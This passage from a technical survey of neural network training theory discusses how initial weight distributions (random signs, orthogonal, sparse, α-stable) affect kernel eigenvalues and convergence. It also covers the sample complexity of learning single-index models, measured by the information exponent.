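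Sparse inputs show what can go wrong. For two orthogonal inputs and Gaussian weights, the off-diagonal entry of the average kernel G is 0.159, and its smallest eigenvalue λ is 0.34. Now let the weights be random signs divided by √d, and let the inputs have length √d:

- If the inputs are proportional to (1, 0, 0, …, 0) and (0, 1, 0, …, 0), the off-diagonal entry is 0.25 and λ is 0.25.
- If they are proportional to (1, 1, 0, …, 0) and (1, −1, 0, …, 0), no hidden unit is ever active on both. The off-diagonal entry is 0 and λ is 0.5.
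- If each has eight non-zero coordinates of equal size, with the same signs in four of them and opposite signs in the other four, the off-diagonal entry is 0.141 and λ is 0.36, already close to the Gaussian value.

So ±1 weights can either raise or lower λ. They have a more serious drawback in low dimensions, where there are only 2^d different weight vectors. Since φ(z) = (z + |z|)/2, every hidden output is a combination of d linear functions and 2^(d−1) absolute values. H therefore has rank at most 2^(d−1) + d, which is 522 for d = 10. With more than 522 inputs in ten dimensions, s₀ is zero at every width, and no starting condition based on s₀ can hold. The whole neural tangent kernel has rank at most d·(2^(d−1) + 1), or 5,130, if no product w·x is zero. Uniform weights avoid this problem because they take infinitely many values.

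In high dimensions the rank limit is irrelevant, but the central limit theorem still does not guarantee a good λ. If every entry of G is off by up to ε, the smallest eigenvalue can be off by up to N·ε. For N = 10,000 and λ = 0.02, this bound guarantees a positive smallest eigenvalue only if the entries match the Gaussian ones to within about two millionths. Celli's theorem for several inputs assumes that the first layer's kernel is invertible, much as Zhu's convergence theorem does for the expected NTK.

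### Units that start exactly at zero

Proofs about training only W also need few hidden units to start close to the point where they switch on or off. For Gaussian weights and inputs of length √d, the probability that w·x lies within r of zero is at most 0.80·r. Uniform weights give almost the same bound, 0.82·r, because a theorem of Keith Ball about slices of a cube implies that the density of w·x is at most 1/√6 for any input of this length.

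Random signs fail this test however small r is, because half of the units start at exactly zero for an input proportional to (1, −1, 0, …, 0). The proof of Du and colleagues needs the fraction of switching units to be at most of order λ_W/N², so it fails at every width. If all d coordinates of an input are ±1, the fraction of units that start at exactly zero shrinks only like 1/√d, and is still about 8% when d = 100.

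Discarding the units that start at zero and relying on the rest works only for a few such inputs. With 20 inputs of this form on separate pairs of coordinates, a hidden unit is away from zero on all of them with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

The argument works again under either of two changes to the assumptions. The first is to give each unit a random bias b, drawn from a continuous distribution. The density of w·x + b then never exceeds the maximum density of b, even when w consists of random signs. The second is to assume that the inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius √d and independent of the weights. Then w·x is the projection of a uniform point onto a fixed direction, and the bound 0.80·r, averaged over the data, holds for random signs too.

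### Random signs as output weights

Many proofs use ±1 output weights without any of these difficulties. The output weights V do not affect whether a hidden unit is active, so they cannot place a unit at the switching point. In the part of the NTK that comes from W, V appears only through the squares Vⱼ², which all equal 1 for random signs. With Gaussian output weights these squares vary, and some units contribute almost nothing. With ±1 weights, the initial output is a sum of terms with random signs, and its tails are as light as in the Gaussian case.

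Razborov combines Gaussian W with ±1 output weights. For inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, training only W converges if the width exceeds both N and (N/d)⁴, up to logarithmic factors. The same width is enough if both layers train with equal, sufficiently small step sizes. For N = 10,000 and d = 1,000, N and (N/d)⁴ are both 10,000. At d = 100, the required width rises to 100 million, while Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's older requirement of N⁴/d³ gives 10 billion.

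Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, call ±1 output weights a standard assumption. They do not assume that W is Gaussian, only that each of its rows has length 1. But their theorems describe the structure of a single gradient and do not prove convergence.

### The starting distribution can change what the network learns

Two starting distributions can both lead to zero training error but produce different functions between the training points. Jin and Montúfar analyse this for ReLU networks with a single input and one hidden layer. Each hidden unit's initial weight w and bias b are drawn from a sub-Gaussian distribution with joint density p(w, b). If one first subtracts a suitable straight line from the labels, a sufficiently wide network trained with small steps reaches zero error on any finite dataset, though the theorem gives no explicit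 width.

They also identify the function the network learns. If f₀ is the network's function before training, the trained function is within order 1/√m of the function g that fits the data and minimises

∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))²/ζ(x) dx, where ζ(x) = ∫ |w|³·p(w, −wx) dw.

The second derivative g″ measures how sharply the curve bends, so 1/ζ(x) sets the size of the penalty for bending at x. A ReLU unit bends the function at −b/w, and ζ(x) is the density of these bending points at x multiplied by the average of w² among the units that bend there. The penalty is therefore smaller where many units bend the function.

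If w and b are independent standard normal variables, the penalty for bending at x is proportional to (1 + x²)², so it is 25 times as large at x = 2 as at x = 0. If b is uniform on (−2, 2) and w is either uniform on (−1, 1) or a random sign, the penalty is constant between −2 and 2. The solution is then a natural cubic spline, the smooth curve formed by bending a thin strip of wood through fixed points.

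Suppose that f₀ is zero and that the training points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Solving the minimisation problem and adding the straight line back gives these values between the points:

| Starting distribution | Value at x = 0.5 | Value at x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.58 |

With uniform weights, the curve is symmetric about x = 1. With Gaussian weights, about 78% of the bending is between 0 and 1, where the penalty on curvature is smaller. Neither curve is more correct, since the data do not determine the curve between the points. Jin and Montúfar also show that a suitable starting distribution can produce any desired penalty function. For networks with several inputs, they obtain a similar result with a more complicated measure of curvature.

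The starting distribution can determine whether a network learns a function. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) studies the full parity, the product of all d coordinates of an input whose coordinates are random signs. Gradient descent learns this function efficiently when the starting weights are random signs, but adding Gaussian noise with a large enough constant standard deviation to those weights makes it fail.

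A short calculation suggests why. For a hidden unit with weights ±1 and an even d, the average of φ(w·x) times the parity has absolute value

2·C(d − 2, d/2 − 1)/2^d,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is about 0.04 for d = 100, so the first gradient step already carries a usable signal. The ReLU is linear on either side of zero, and the linear parts cancel in the average. The signal comes entirely from the kink, and it survives because w·x often lands exactly on it. Gaussian noise spreads these values out, which presumably destroys the signal. The exact zeros that break the bound on switching units are thus useful here.

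### Orthogonal matrices

The starting weights may also depend on one another, as they do in a random orthogonal matrix, whose rows must be perpendicular. Such a matrix preserves the length of every vector. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) compares orthogonal and Gaussian initialisation in networks without an activation function. These networks represent only linear functions, but their loss is still not convex in the weights.

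With scaled orthogonal matrices, gradient descent converges at a width that does not depend on the number of layers L. The width must be at least the input dimension and at least a constant times

ρ·c²·(k·(1 + ‖M‖²) + log(R/p)).

Here k is the number of outputs, M is the best linear map, R is the rank of X, and p is the allowed probability of failure. The number c is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XXᵀ, and ρ is ‖X‖_F²/‖X‖². With the largest step size the theorem allows, each step multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − 1/(4c), about the same rate as for ordinary linear regression.

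For Gaussian weights, the width has to grow almost in proportion to the depth L. If every layer has at most order L^(1−γ) units for some γ > 0, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays close to that of a zero-output network for a number of steps exponential in L^γ. Du and Hu had earlier proved convergence from a Gaussian start at a width proportional to L, up to logarithms, so the required dependence on depth is nearly known.

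The cause is that typical vectors shrink even though the average squared length stays the same. A Gaussian layer of width m multiplies the squared length by a random factor whose average is 1 but whose logarithm averages about −1/m. After L layers, a typical vector has shrunk to about exp(−L/(2m)) of its original length. This fraction is 0.70 for 700 layers of 1,000 units, but less than 10⁻¹⁵ for 700 layers of ten units. The gradients shrink in a similar way.

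Hu and colleagues trained linear networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700. With Gaussian weights, the smallest width at which training worked grew linearly with depth, whereas with orthogonal weights it hardly changed. The inputs had 1,024 dimensions, so all the networks were narrower than the theorem requires. The advantage of orthogonal weights therefore appears to extend to widths the theorem doesn't cover.

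Huang, Du and Xu (2020), in *On the Neural Tangent Kernel of Deep Networks with Orthogonal Initialization*, find that for non-linear networks of fixed depth, orthogonal and Gaussian starts have the same NTK at infinite width, and that it stays constant during training. The orthogonal start therefore has no advantage in this limit. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because exp(−L/(2m)) tends to 1 as the width m grows and the depth L stays fixed.

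Their experiments agree with both. Gaussian and orthogonal starting weights gave nearly identical learning curves in a five-layer tanh network of width 800 and a nine-layer ReLU network of width 1,600, both trained with small step sizes. Tanh networks with 50 to 200 layers of 400 units, trained with larger step sizes, learned faster from orthogonal weights, and the gap grew with depth. The variances in those runs kept the tanh units in their nearly linear range, so the networks resembled the linear networks of Hu and colleagues.

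An orthogonal start changes very little for a single wide hidden layer. If the columns of W are perpendicular, have equal length and point in uniformly random directions, each row of W still has a rotation-invariant distribution, so the average ReLU kernel G is exactly the same as with Gaussian weights. The norm ‖W‖ is exactly √(m/d), slightly below the typical Gaussian value of 1 + √(m/d). But the rows are no longer independent, so the matrix Chernoff step that bounds s₀ from below would need a new proof.

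### Sparse and low-rank weights

*Beyond IID weights* (2023) extends the Gaussian limit to deep networks with sparse or low-rank weights, which take less memory and computation. Suppose each weight is non-zero with probability 10%, independently of the others, and the non-zero weights are rescaled to keep the variance. A unit fed by a layer of 10,000 units then sums about 1,000 terms, enough for the central limit theorem to make the result approximately normal. The theorem of Balasubramanian and Ross covers this case because the rescaled moments stay bounded as the width grows. If each unit instead keeps only ten incoming weights at every width, the distribution of the weights continues to matter, unless they are Gaussian and the connections are fixed so that every sum has the same variance.

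Sparse first-layer weights bring back the problem of exact zeros, even if the non-zero weights are Gaussian. If an input has ten non-zero coordinates and 10% of the weights are non-zero, 35% of the hidden units receive exactly zero.

A low-rank weight matrix is a product AB, where B maps the previous layer's outputs to R numbers and A combines these into the inputs of the next layer. If both factors are Gaussian, all units in the layer share one random variance, which depends on B. Its relative standard deviation is √(2/R), or 45% for R = 10 and 4.5% for R = 1,000. The limit is therefore still Gaussian if the rank grows with the width, but at a fixed rank it is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. Balasubramanian and Ross mention such limits for networks whose weights share a random variance, and note that these limits can have heavy tails.

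A low rank in the first layer does more harm, because the hidden units then depend on only R combinations of the input coordinates. With rank 1, every hidden output is a multiple of φ(u·x) or φ(−u·x) for the same vector u, so H has rank at most 2 and s₀ is zero for any three inputs. With rank 3, the network in effect receives three-dimensional inputs, and for 10,000 of these in random directions, λ is of order 10⁻⁸ or less.

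## Heavy-tailed starting weights

The shape of the weight distribution stops mattering in a wide layer only if the weights have finite variance. Sums of weights with infinite variance approach α-stable distributions instead of a Gaussian, and networks initialised with such weights differ from those initialised with Gaussian weights even at infinite width.

### Why a few weights dominate

A symmetric random variable S is α-stable with scale σ if

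E exp(izS) = exp(−σ^α·|z|^α) for every real z,

where i is the imaginary unit and α is above 0 and at most 2. At α = 2 this is a Gaussian with variance 2σ², and at α = 1 it is the Cauchy distribution. For every α below 2, the tail falls like u^(−α), so the variance is infinite.

When independent variables are added, the averages on the left multiply. The sum of m independent copies of S therefore has the average exp(−m·σ^α·|z|^α), so it is distributed like m^(1/α)·S. Dividing by √m, as in the central limit theorem, does not keep the spread constant. For example, a sum of 10,000 Cauchy variables divided by 100 is still 100 times as spread out as one of them. Dividing by m^(1/α) does keep the spread constant, but the result is α-stable for every m and never becomes Gaussian.

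The central limit theorem fails here because it requires each term to be negligible compared with the sum. Among m Cauchy variables with scale 1, on average one exceeds 0.64·m in size, while the median size of their sum is m. The largest term is thus comparable to the sum at any m. For standard Gaussian variables, the ratio of these two sizes is 5.8% at m = 10,000 and 0.7% at m = 1,000,000.

Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, noted that stable distributions can have "quite different effects" from Gaussian ones. Deleting any one hidden unit from a wide Gaussian network leaves the output practically unchanged, but with stable output weights, a few units have a visible effect however wide the layer is. Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, credit Neal with the idea that such units can represent "hidden features", meaning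 individual properties of the input that affect the output. Before training, these features are random, so they may not be useful. Different outputs also seldom share them, because a unit with a very large weight to one output seldom has a very large weight to another.

### The extra logarithm for ReLU networks

*Large-width asymptotics and training dynamics of α-Stable ReLU neural networks* (Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti, 2024) extends the convergence theory to heavy-tailed starting weights. A first version appeared in 2022 as *Large-width asymptotics for ReLU neural networks with α-Stable initializations*. The network has one hidden layer and no biases, and all entries of W and V are independent α-stable variables with the same α below 2.

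The first step is to find a divisor that keeps the output from vanishing or exploding as the width m grows. For Gaussian weights, the divisor is √m, whatever the activation. For α-stable weights, it is m^(1/α) if the activation is bounded, but (m log m)^(1/α) for the ReLU. The table gives these divisors for m = 10,000.

| α | Bounded activation | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 464 | 2,040 |
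| 1 (Cauchy) | 10,000 | 92,100 |

The logarithm appears because each term of the output is a product of two heavy-tailed numbers, an output weight and a hidden output. The product can exceed z when the first factor is about 1 and the second about z, or when they are about 10 and z/10, or 100 and z/100, and so on. These combinations are all about equally likely, and their number grows like log z.

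Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *α-Stable Convergence of Heavy-Tailed Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks*, work this out for weights that exceed u in size with probability exactly u^(−α) for u ≥ 1. For the input (1, 0, …, 0), a term of the output exceeds z in size with probability

½·z^(−α)·(1 + α·log z).

With α = 1 and z = 10,000, the bracket is about 10. A bounded activation avoids the problem because then only the output weight can be very large.

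Favaro and colleagues describe the limiting outputs through a measure concentrated on finitely many directions. Written out, their formula means that the untrained network approaches the random function

f(x) = Σₖ (Aₖ·φ(xₖ) + Bₖ·φ(−xₖ)),

where x₁ to x_d are the coordinates of a single input and all the Aₖ and Bₖ are independent α-stable variables. The terms that dominate the output mostly come from rows of W with unusually large entries. Such a row typically has only one very large entry, so its unit responds to a single coordinate.

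The limiting function is therefore much simpler than the random function of a wide Gaussian network. On the unit square, where both coordinates are positive, it is exactly linear. Networks approach this limit slowly as the width m grows, because the share of the other terms shrinks only like 1/log m. Favaro and colleagues plot random networks on the unit square at widths from 64 to 4,096, and log m is only 8.3 at the largest width.

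### A kernel that stays random

After division by m, both parts of the NTK, HHᵀ and the part from W, are averages over m independent hidden units. With Gaussian weights these averages have finite means, so the kernel converges to a fixed matrix by the law of large numbers.

With stable weights, the squared output weights Vⱼ² in the part from W have tail index α/2, which is below 1, so their mean is infinite. Favaro and colleagues prove that both parts, after division by m^(2/α), converge in distribution to independent (α/2)-stable random matrices. To keep the speed of training constant as m grows, the learning rate has to be (log m)^(2/α), which is about 85 for α = 1 and m = 10,000.

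A network with Cauchy weights and the single training input (1, 0, …, 0) shows how large the randomness is. The kernel is then one number, and the limit theorem gives its distribution as that of

2/(π·Z²),

where Z is a standard normal variable. In 90% of runs it lies between 0.17 and 162. With standard Gaussian weights the corresponding number tends to 1, and in a network of 10,000 units it varies from run to run by about 1.7%.

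Two runs of the same wide network with different random seeds can therefore start learning at speeds that differ by a factor of hundreds, and making the network wider does not narrow the gap. The kernel also determines how correcting the error on one training input changes the output on other inputs. Two very wide Gaussian networks start from different functions but make these corrections in the same way. With stable weights the corrections also differ, so two runs may disagree on new inputs both because they start from different functions and because they correct errors differently.

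### The smallest eigenvalue

For Gaussian initial weights, the proof requires the limiting kernel's smallest eigenvalue to be positive, and the matrix Chernoff inequality then extends this to finite width. The limiting kernel is random when the weights are heavy-tailed, so its smallest eigenvalue is also random. Favaro and colleagues therefore prove that for every failure probability p there is a λ₀ > 0 such that, if the width m is large enough, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue at initialisation exceeds λ₀ with probability at least 1 − p.

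The kernel's mean is infinite, so they cannot compare the kernel with it. Their proof instead shows that the limiting matrices have a density on a suitable space of matrices, and so are singular with probability zero. This establishes that λ₀ exists but gives no estimate of its size.

In the one-input example, λ₀ is 0.17 for p = 5% and still 0.042 for p = 0.01%. As with heavy-tailed inputs, extreme terms can make this kernel very large but not very small.

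### Reaching zero training loss

The last step is to show that training does not bring the smallest eigenvalue close to zero. Like Polaczyk and Cyranka for Gaussian weights, Favaro and colleagues do this using only HHᵀ. They allow the weights to move by up to (log m)^(2/α), so H changes by at most that distance times ‖X‖. For large m, this change is negligible compared with the largest entries of H, which are of order m^(1/α).

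The resulting theorem covers gradient flow with fixed, linearly independent training inputs of length 1. For every p there is a λ₀ > 0 such that, for m large enough, the squared error at time t is at most exp(−λ₀·t) times its initial value, with probability at least 1 − p. In optimisation, this kind of exponential decay is called a linear rate. The theorem gives no explicit width, so one cannot compare it with N^1.25.

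Linear independence is a severe restriction because it requires N ≤ d, which rules out MNIST and the earlier example of 10,000 inputs of dimension 100. Theorems for Gaussian weights require only that no two inputs be parallel.

The restriction comes from relying on HHᵀ. After division by m^(2/α), only the rows of W with one huge entry contribute to the limit, and the contribution of each depends on the coordinate and sign of that entry. There are 2d such pairs, so the limit of HHᵀ is a linear combination of 2d rank-1 matrices. Its rank is therefore at most 2d, and its smallest eigenvalue is zero when N exceeds 2d.

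The part of the NTK from W does not have this defect. If no two inputs are parallel, its limit has a positive smallest eigenvalue. But Favaro and colleagues leave open whether this part stays close to its starting value during training.

A rough calculation suggests that it may not. The largest output weight is of order m^(1/α), so the derivative of the output with respect to the corresponding row of W is of order (log m)^(−1/α). Multiplying by the learning rate gives (log m)^(1/α), so the row can move by an amount that grows slowly with m, although its starting length does not depend on m. The few hidden units with the largest output weights can then change direction completely and switch on or off for some inputs. In a wide Gaussian network, each row moves by only order 1/√m. If the calculation is right, the units that Neal singled out can learn their features instead of keeping random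 ones.

For the same reason, nobody has shown that training a wide stable network is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts new outputs from a fixed kernel. This equivalence holds for Gaussian weights in the infinite-width limit.

When α is above 1, linear independence appears to be unnecessary for reaching zero loss. If one divides the output by (m log m)^(1/α), the simpler starting condition, s₀² > 2·‖X‖·‖r₀‖, becomes

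s₀² > 2·(m log m)^(1/α)·‖X‖·‖r₀‖.

If no two inputs are parallel, the hidden units with rows of ordinary size are enough to make s₀² at least of order m. The initial error ‖r₀‖ stays bounded with any chosen probability. m grows faster than (m log m)^(1/α) exactly when α > 1, so in that case the condition holds for a wide enough network. However, the guaranteed rate is worse than in the published theorem, shrinking like m^(1−2/α), or m^(−1/3) for α = 1.5.

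### The spectrum when everything grows together

Favaro and colleagues keep the inputs fixed while the width grows. Guionnet and Piccolo (2025), in *Global Law of Conjugate Kernel Random Matrices with Heavy-Tailed Weights*, let the number of inputs, their dimension and the number of hidden units grow in proportion. They study the matrix f(WX)f(WX)ᵀ, where f is the activation and the columns of X are the inputs. Its entries are inner products between hidden units rather than between inputs, but it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as HHᵀ.

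Their assumptions are:

- The weights are independent and symmetric. They may be α-stable, divided by d^(1/α), or sparse, with a bounded average number of non-zero weights per hidden unit however large d is.
- The entries of the inputs are independent and symmetric, with finite moments of every order.
- The activation is bounded, odd and smooth, which excludes the ReLU.

The paper also requires f to be square-integrable. Taken literally, this condition excludes tanh and sin, which the paper lists as examples, and arctan, which it uses in its simulation.

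Heavy-tailed weights make hidden units much more correlated than light-tailed ones do. If two units both have a non-zero sparse weight on the same coordinate, their inputs share a term that does not shrink as d grows. With dense Gaussian weights, each coordinate contributes only a fraction of order 1/√d to a unit's input, and two units are nearly uncorrelated.

For stable weights, the largest entry in each row plays the role of the non-zero weights. In a network with 6,500 hidden units and inputs of dimension 10,000, about 48% of the units share the coordinate of their largest weight with at least one other unit. The same effect occurs when heavy-tailed inputs have a common dominant coordinate.

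Guionnet and Piccolo prove that, after division by the number of inputs, the average of the k-th powers of the eigenvalues converges to a fixed number for every k. For stable weights with Gaussian inputs, and for sparse weights, they also prove that the histogram of the eigenvalues converges to a fixed distribution. This limit depends on more than the variance of the weights, and all its moments are finite because the activation f is bounded. Without an activation, heavy-tailed weights would typically give the eigenvalues a heavy-tailed distribution.

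The simulation used 10,000 Gaussian inputs of dimension 10,000 and 6,500 hidden units. The eigenvalues were widely spread for small α and became more concentrated as α rose towards 2. Guionnet and Piccolo conjecture but do not prove that the limiting distribution is unbounded above, and that sums over the eigenvalues fluctuate on the usual scale of the central limit theorem.

These results do not show that s₀ is positive. A limiting histogram gives the fraction of eigenvalues in each interval, and one eigenvalue among N contributes only 1/N, which tends to zero as N grows. For example, replacing one of 10,000 inputs with a copy of another makes s₀ zero but shifts the cumulative histogram by at most 0.0001 at any point. A lower bound on s₀ would require a separate proof that no eigenvalue lies below the bulk and that the bulk is bounded away from zero. In the simulation, s₀ was zero because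 there were fewer hidden units than inputs.

### Deep networks

For deep networks, the theory mainly describes the start of training. In 2020, Favaro and colleagues proved that the outputs converge to a stable limit when all layers grow together, provided that the activation grows more slowly than linearly. For a single input, the scale σₗ of the limit at layer l follows from that of the layer before:

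σₗ^α = σ_b^α + σ_w^α·E|φ(S)|^α,

where S is α-stable with scale σₗ₋₁, and σ_b and σ_w are the scales of the biases and weights. The formula also shows why the theorem excludes the ReLU. An α-stable variable with α < 2 has an infinite moment of order α, so the right-hand side would be infinite.

Jung and colleagues show that the weights don't have to be exactly stable, as long as they are symmetric and their tails fall like u^(−α), up to factors that vary more slowly than any power. Layers may have different values of α, and some layers may have weights with finite variance. The biases must still be stable.

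With stable weights, their condition allows the ReLU if every layer has a smaller α than the layer before it. For example, a network can have Gaussian weights in the first layer and α = 1.5 in the second. Its output then only has to be divided by m^(1/1.5), without the logarithm, and its dominant units respond to random directions instead of single coordinates. Neal had already suggested that combining Gaussian and other stable weights would be most interesting in networks with more than one hidden layer.

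There is no corresponding convergence theorem for training deep stable networks. Favaro and colleagues expect their method to extend to these networks if the layers grow to infinite width one after another, though with longer calculations. They consider simultaneous growth harder. The outputs of very deep networks are known to lose almost all useful dependence on the input. In 2020, Favaro and colleagues suggested that stable weights might slow this loss, but they did not test the idea.

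### Evidence of a practical gain

The theorems do not imply that a heavy-tailed start improves training or predictions, and there is little direct experimental evidence that it does. The 2024 paper of Favaro and colleagues illustrates its results only with untrained networks. It states that wide stable networks trained by gradient descent classify more accurately than Gaussian ones, but the experiments it cites, by Fortuin and others, tested heavy-tailed priors in Bayesian networks. Unlike starting weights, which only determine where gradient descent begins, a prior influences the final answer throughout the computation.

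The same distinction applies to *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024), which develops a method for Bayesian prediction with infinite-variance weights in deep networks. The random kernel is an advantage there because conditioning on the data can change its distribution, which lets the model learn features. A fair test for gradient descent would train the same architecture from weights drawn from Gaussian and stable distributions, tune the learning rate separately for each, and repeat the runs with many random seeds, since a single unusually favourable kernel could skew the comparison.

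## Input distributions when the network must learn a hidden direction

The theorems so far show that gradient descent fits the training labels. They give little information about whether the network learns features that carry over to new inputs, because most of the proofs keep the weights close to their starting values.

Such lazy training adds a combination of N functions to the network's output, one for each training input. These functions depend on the inputs and the starting weights but not on the labels. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the sphere and the label is a spherical harmonic of degree 3 that depends only on the input's projection onto a hidden direction u. There are about d³/6 independent harmonics of this degree, and if u is random, the label's average squared correlation is the same with each of them. N functions that do not depend on u can therefore explain, on average,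 at most a fraction 6N/d³ of the label's variance on new inputs. For N = 10,000 and d = 1,000, this limit is 0.006%, even if the training error is zero. For degree 2, the limit is 2N/d², or 2%.

A network that turns its weights towards u can do far better. To study this, theorists use the single-index model, in which the label is

y = g(u·x)

for an unknown unit vector u and a function g of one variable, called the link function. Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, contrast learning in this model with the lazy regime, in which a network cannot learn features.

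### Why the inputs are usually exactly Gaussian

The simplest learner is a single hidden unit g(w·x) with g known, so training only has to rotate the unit weight vector w until it matches u. Let q = w·u be their overlap. If the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, w·x and u·x are jointly normal with correlation q, so the average loss over all inputs depends only on q.

Many early results rely on this simplification. Li and Yuan (2017), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation*, proved that stochastic gradient descent recovers the weights of a particular kind of ReLU network from Gaussian inputs. Their proof starts from an exact formula for the average gradient in terms of the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. They acknowledged that real inputs need not be Gaussian, but expected the analysis to extend to any rotation-invariant distribution.

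With standard Gaussian inputs, every hidden direction u is equally difficult to learn, but sub-Gaussian tails do not guarantee this. Suppose the inputs x are vectors of random signs, which are sub-Gaussian, and the labels are g(u·x) with g(z) = z² − 1. If u is the first coordinate axis, u·x is always 1 or −1, so every label is zero and the data contain no information about which axis u is. If u is (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2, the label is the product of the first two coordinates of x, so the data do contain information about u.

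### The information exponent

Write g as a sum of μⱼ·hⱼ, where the hⱼ are the Hermite polynomials that the kernel calculation used earlier. As in that calculation, but with the roles of inputs and weights exchanged, all cross terms average to zero. The average loss is

Σⱼ μⱼ²·(1 − q^j).

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) defines the information exponent k. For Gaussian inputs, k is the smallest j ≥ 1 with μⱼ ≠ 0. Near q = 0, the slope of the loss is proportional to q^(k−1), so the loss is flatter there when k is larger.

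For g(z) = z² − 1, which is √2·h₂, the average loss is 2(1 − q²) and k = 2. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, which is √6·h₃, the average loss is 6(1 − q³) and k = 3. Both z³ and z have k = 1, but z³ − 3z has k = 3, so small changes to g can make a large difference. The ReLU has k = 1.

### What a random start costs

The squared overlaps of w with d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so a random w has an average squared overlap of 1/d with the hidden direction u. Its typical overlap is therefore 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. Even the best of a million random starts would typically have an overlap of only about 0.05, so training begins where the loss is flattest.

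Gradient flow on the average loss gives dq/dt = 4q(1 − q²) for z² − 1 and dq/dt = 18q²(1 − q²) for z³ − 3z. Starting from q = 0.01, the overlap takes 1.0 units of time to reach ½ in the quadratic case and 5.5 in the cubic case. It then takes only 0.6 and 0.2 units to go from ½ to 0.99. If d rises to a million, the starting overlap falls to 0.001 and the times to reach ½ become 1.6 and 55.

These figures assume that the learner sees the average loss. Online gradient descent sees one new example at each step and never reuses it, so the number of steps equals the number of samples N. Write the step size as η/d. Near the start, each step raises the overlap by about η·q^(k−1)/d on average and also moves it randomly by about η/d. Over N steps the random movements add up to about η√N/d, which must stay below the initial overlap of 1/√d. This requires N·η² ≤ d. The systematic gain must reach 1/√d,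 which requires N·η ≥ d^(k/2). Squaring the second inequality and dividing by the first gives

N ≥ d^(k−1).

For k = 2, the overlap also has to double about ½·log₂ d times, and each doubling takes equally long, which adds a logarithmic factor. Ben Arous and colleagues make this argument rigorous. Their theorems, in the table, assume that g is known and that the initial overlap is positive. For even k the second assumption loses no generality, because −u fits as well as u.

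| Link function | k | Training fails with far fewer samples than | Training succeeds with far more samples than | The two thresholds for d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, z, z³ | 1 | d | d | 10,000 |
| z² − 1, \|z\| | 2 | d·log d | d·(log d)² | 92,000 and 850,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | d²·(log d)² | 100 million and 8.5 billion |

Once the overlap is a fixed positive number, on the order of d more samples are enough for every k. In simulations with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues gave the learner 300,000 samples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, and the learner used almost all of them to leave the region of small overlap. When they started it at an overlap of ½, it converged quickly in both cases.

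The theorems require small steps and assume that w is reset to length 1 after each one. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove that ordinary stochastic gradient descent also needs about d^(k−1) samples, or d if k = 1, for bounded g and networks with one hidden layer. Their main theorem assumes sub-Gaussian inputs whose lengths concentrate, and independent sub-Gaussian starting weights. It also requires the gradients with respect to the hidden units' inputs to be bounded, and typically not much smaller than their bound. Under these assumptions, the weights move much like a random walk as long as the average gradient is small. They return to Gaussian inputs to show that the average gradient is small and to obtain the power k − 1. Sub-Gaussian assumptions are therefore much more useful for proving that training is slow than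 for proving that it succeeds.

The information exponent k is defined for a function g that stays fixed as d grows. Barzilai and Shamir also consider labels sin(√d·u·x), for which k = 1 but the first Hermite coefficient is only √d·exp(−d/2). With a step size of at most 1/d, a network of polynomial width makes almost no progress on these labels for exp(d^(1/3)) steps.

Other training methods need fewer samples than the number in the 2020 theorem. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, report that averaging the loss over nearby weights lowers the count to about d^(k/2). Taking two steps on the same example can lower it further, because the second step then depends on powers of the label. For example, y = z³ − 3z has information exponent 3, but the average of y²·(z² − 1) is 36, so y² has information exponent 2. The generative exponent is the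 smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. For polynomial g, two steps per example reduce the count to order d, up to logarithms. But Tsiolis and colleagues prove that the first step must be large. If it is too small, the method needs d^(k−1) samples again.

### Spherically symmetric inputs

A distribution is spherically symmetric if rotations leave it unchanged. Each input is then a random length times an independent, uniformly random direction. This class includes Gaussian vectors, uniform points on a sphere and multivariate Student distributions.

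Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, replace Hermite polynomials with spherical harmonics of the input's direction. For each degree ℓ, consider the harmonic that depends only on the angle between the input and u. Let v_ℓ be the share of its variance that one can predict from the label and the length of the input. The number of samples needed is then, up to constants and logarithms,

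- the larger of d and √d/v₁ for ℓ = 1;
- d/v₂ for ℓ = 2;
- d^(ℓ/2)/v_ℓ for ℓ ≥ 3, using a method based on large matrices, or d^(ℓ−1)/v_ℓ using online gradient descent, which takes less computing time.

The learner can choose the degree that requires the least data or computation. The results assume that the labels contain noise and that the learner knows how the labels depend on the projection and the length. Joshi and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds for two broad classes of algorithms, but the claim that these bounds hold for all polynomial-time algorithms is a conjecture.

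For Gaussian inputs, one method can use both the fewest samples and the least time, up to a logarithmic factor. This may not be possible for other symmetric problems. Joshi and colleagues construct an example in which one method needs about d⁵ samples and d¹⁰ computing steps, while another needs about d⁶ samples and d⁸ steps.

They also find a cost to rescaling all inputs to the same length, which the theorems on training error often require. Let r be the length of a Gaussian input and c the cosine of its angle with u. Then

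z³ − 3z = r³·(c³ − 3c/(d + 2)) + 3r·(r²/(d + 2) − 1)·c.

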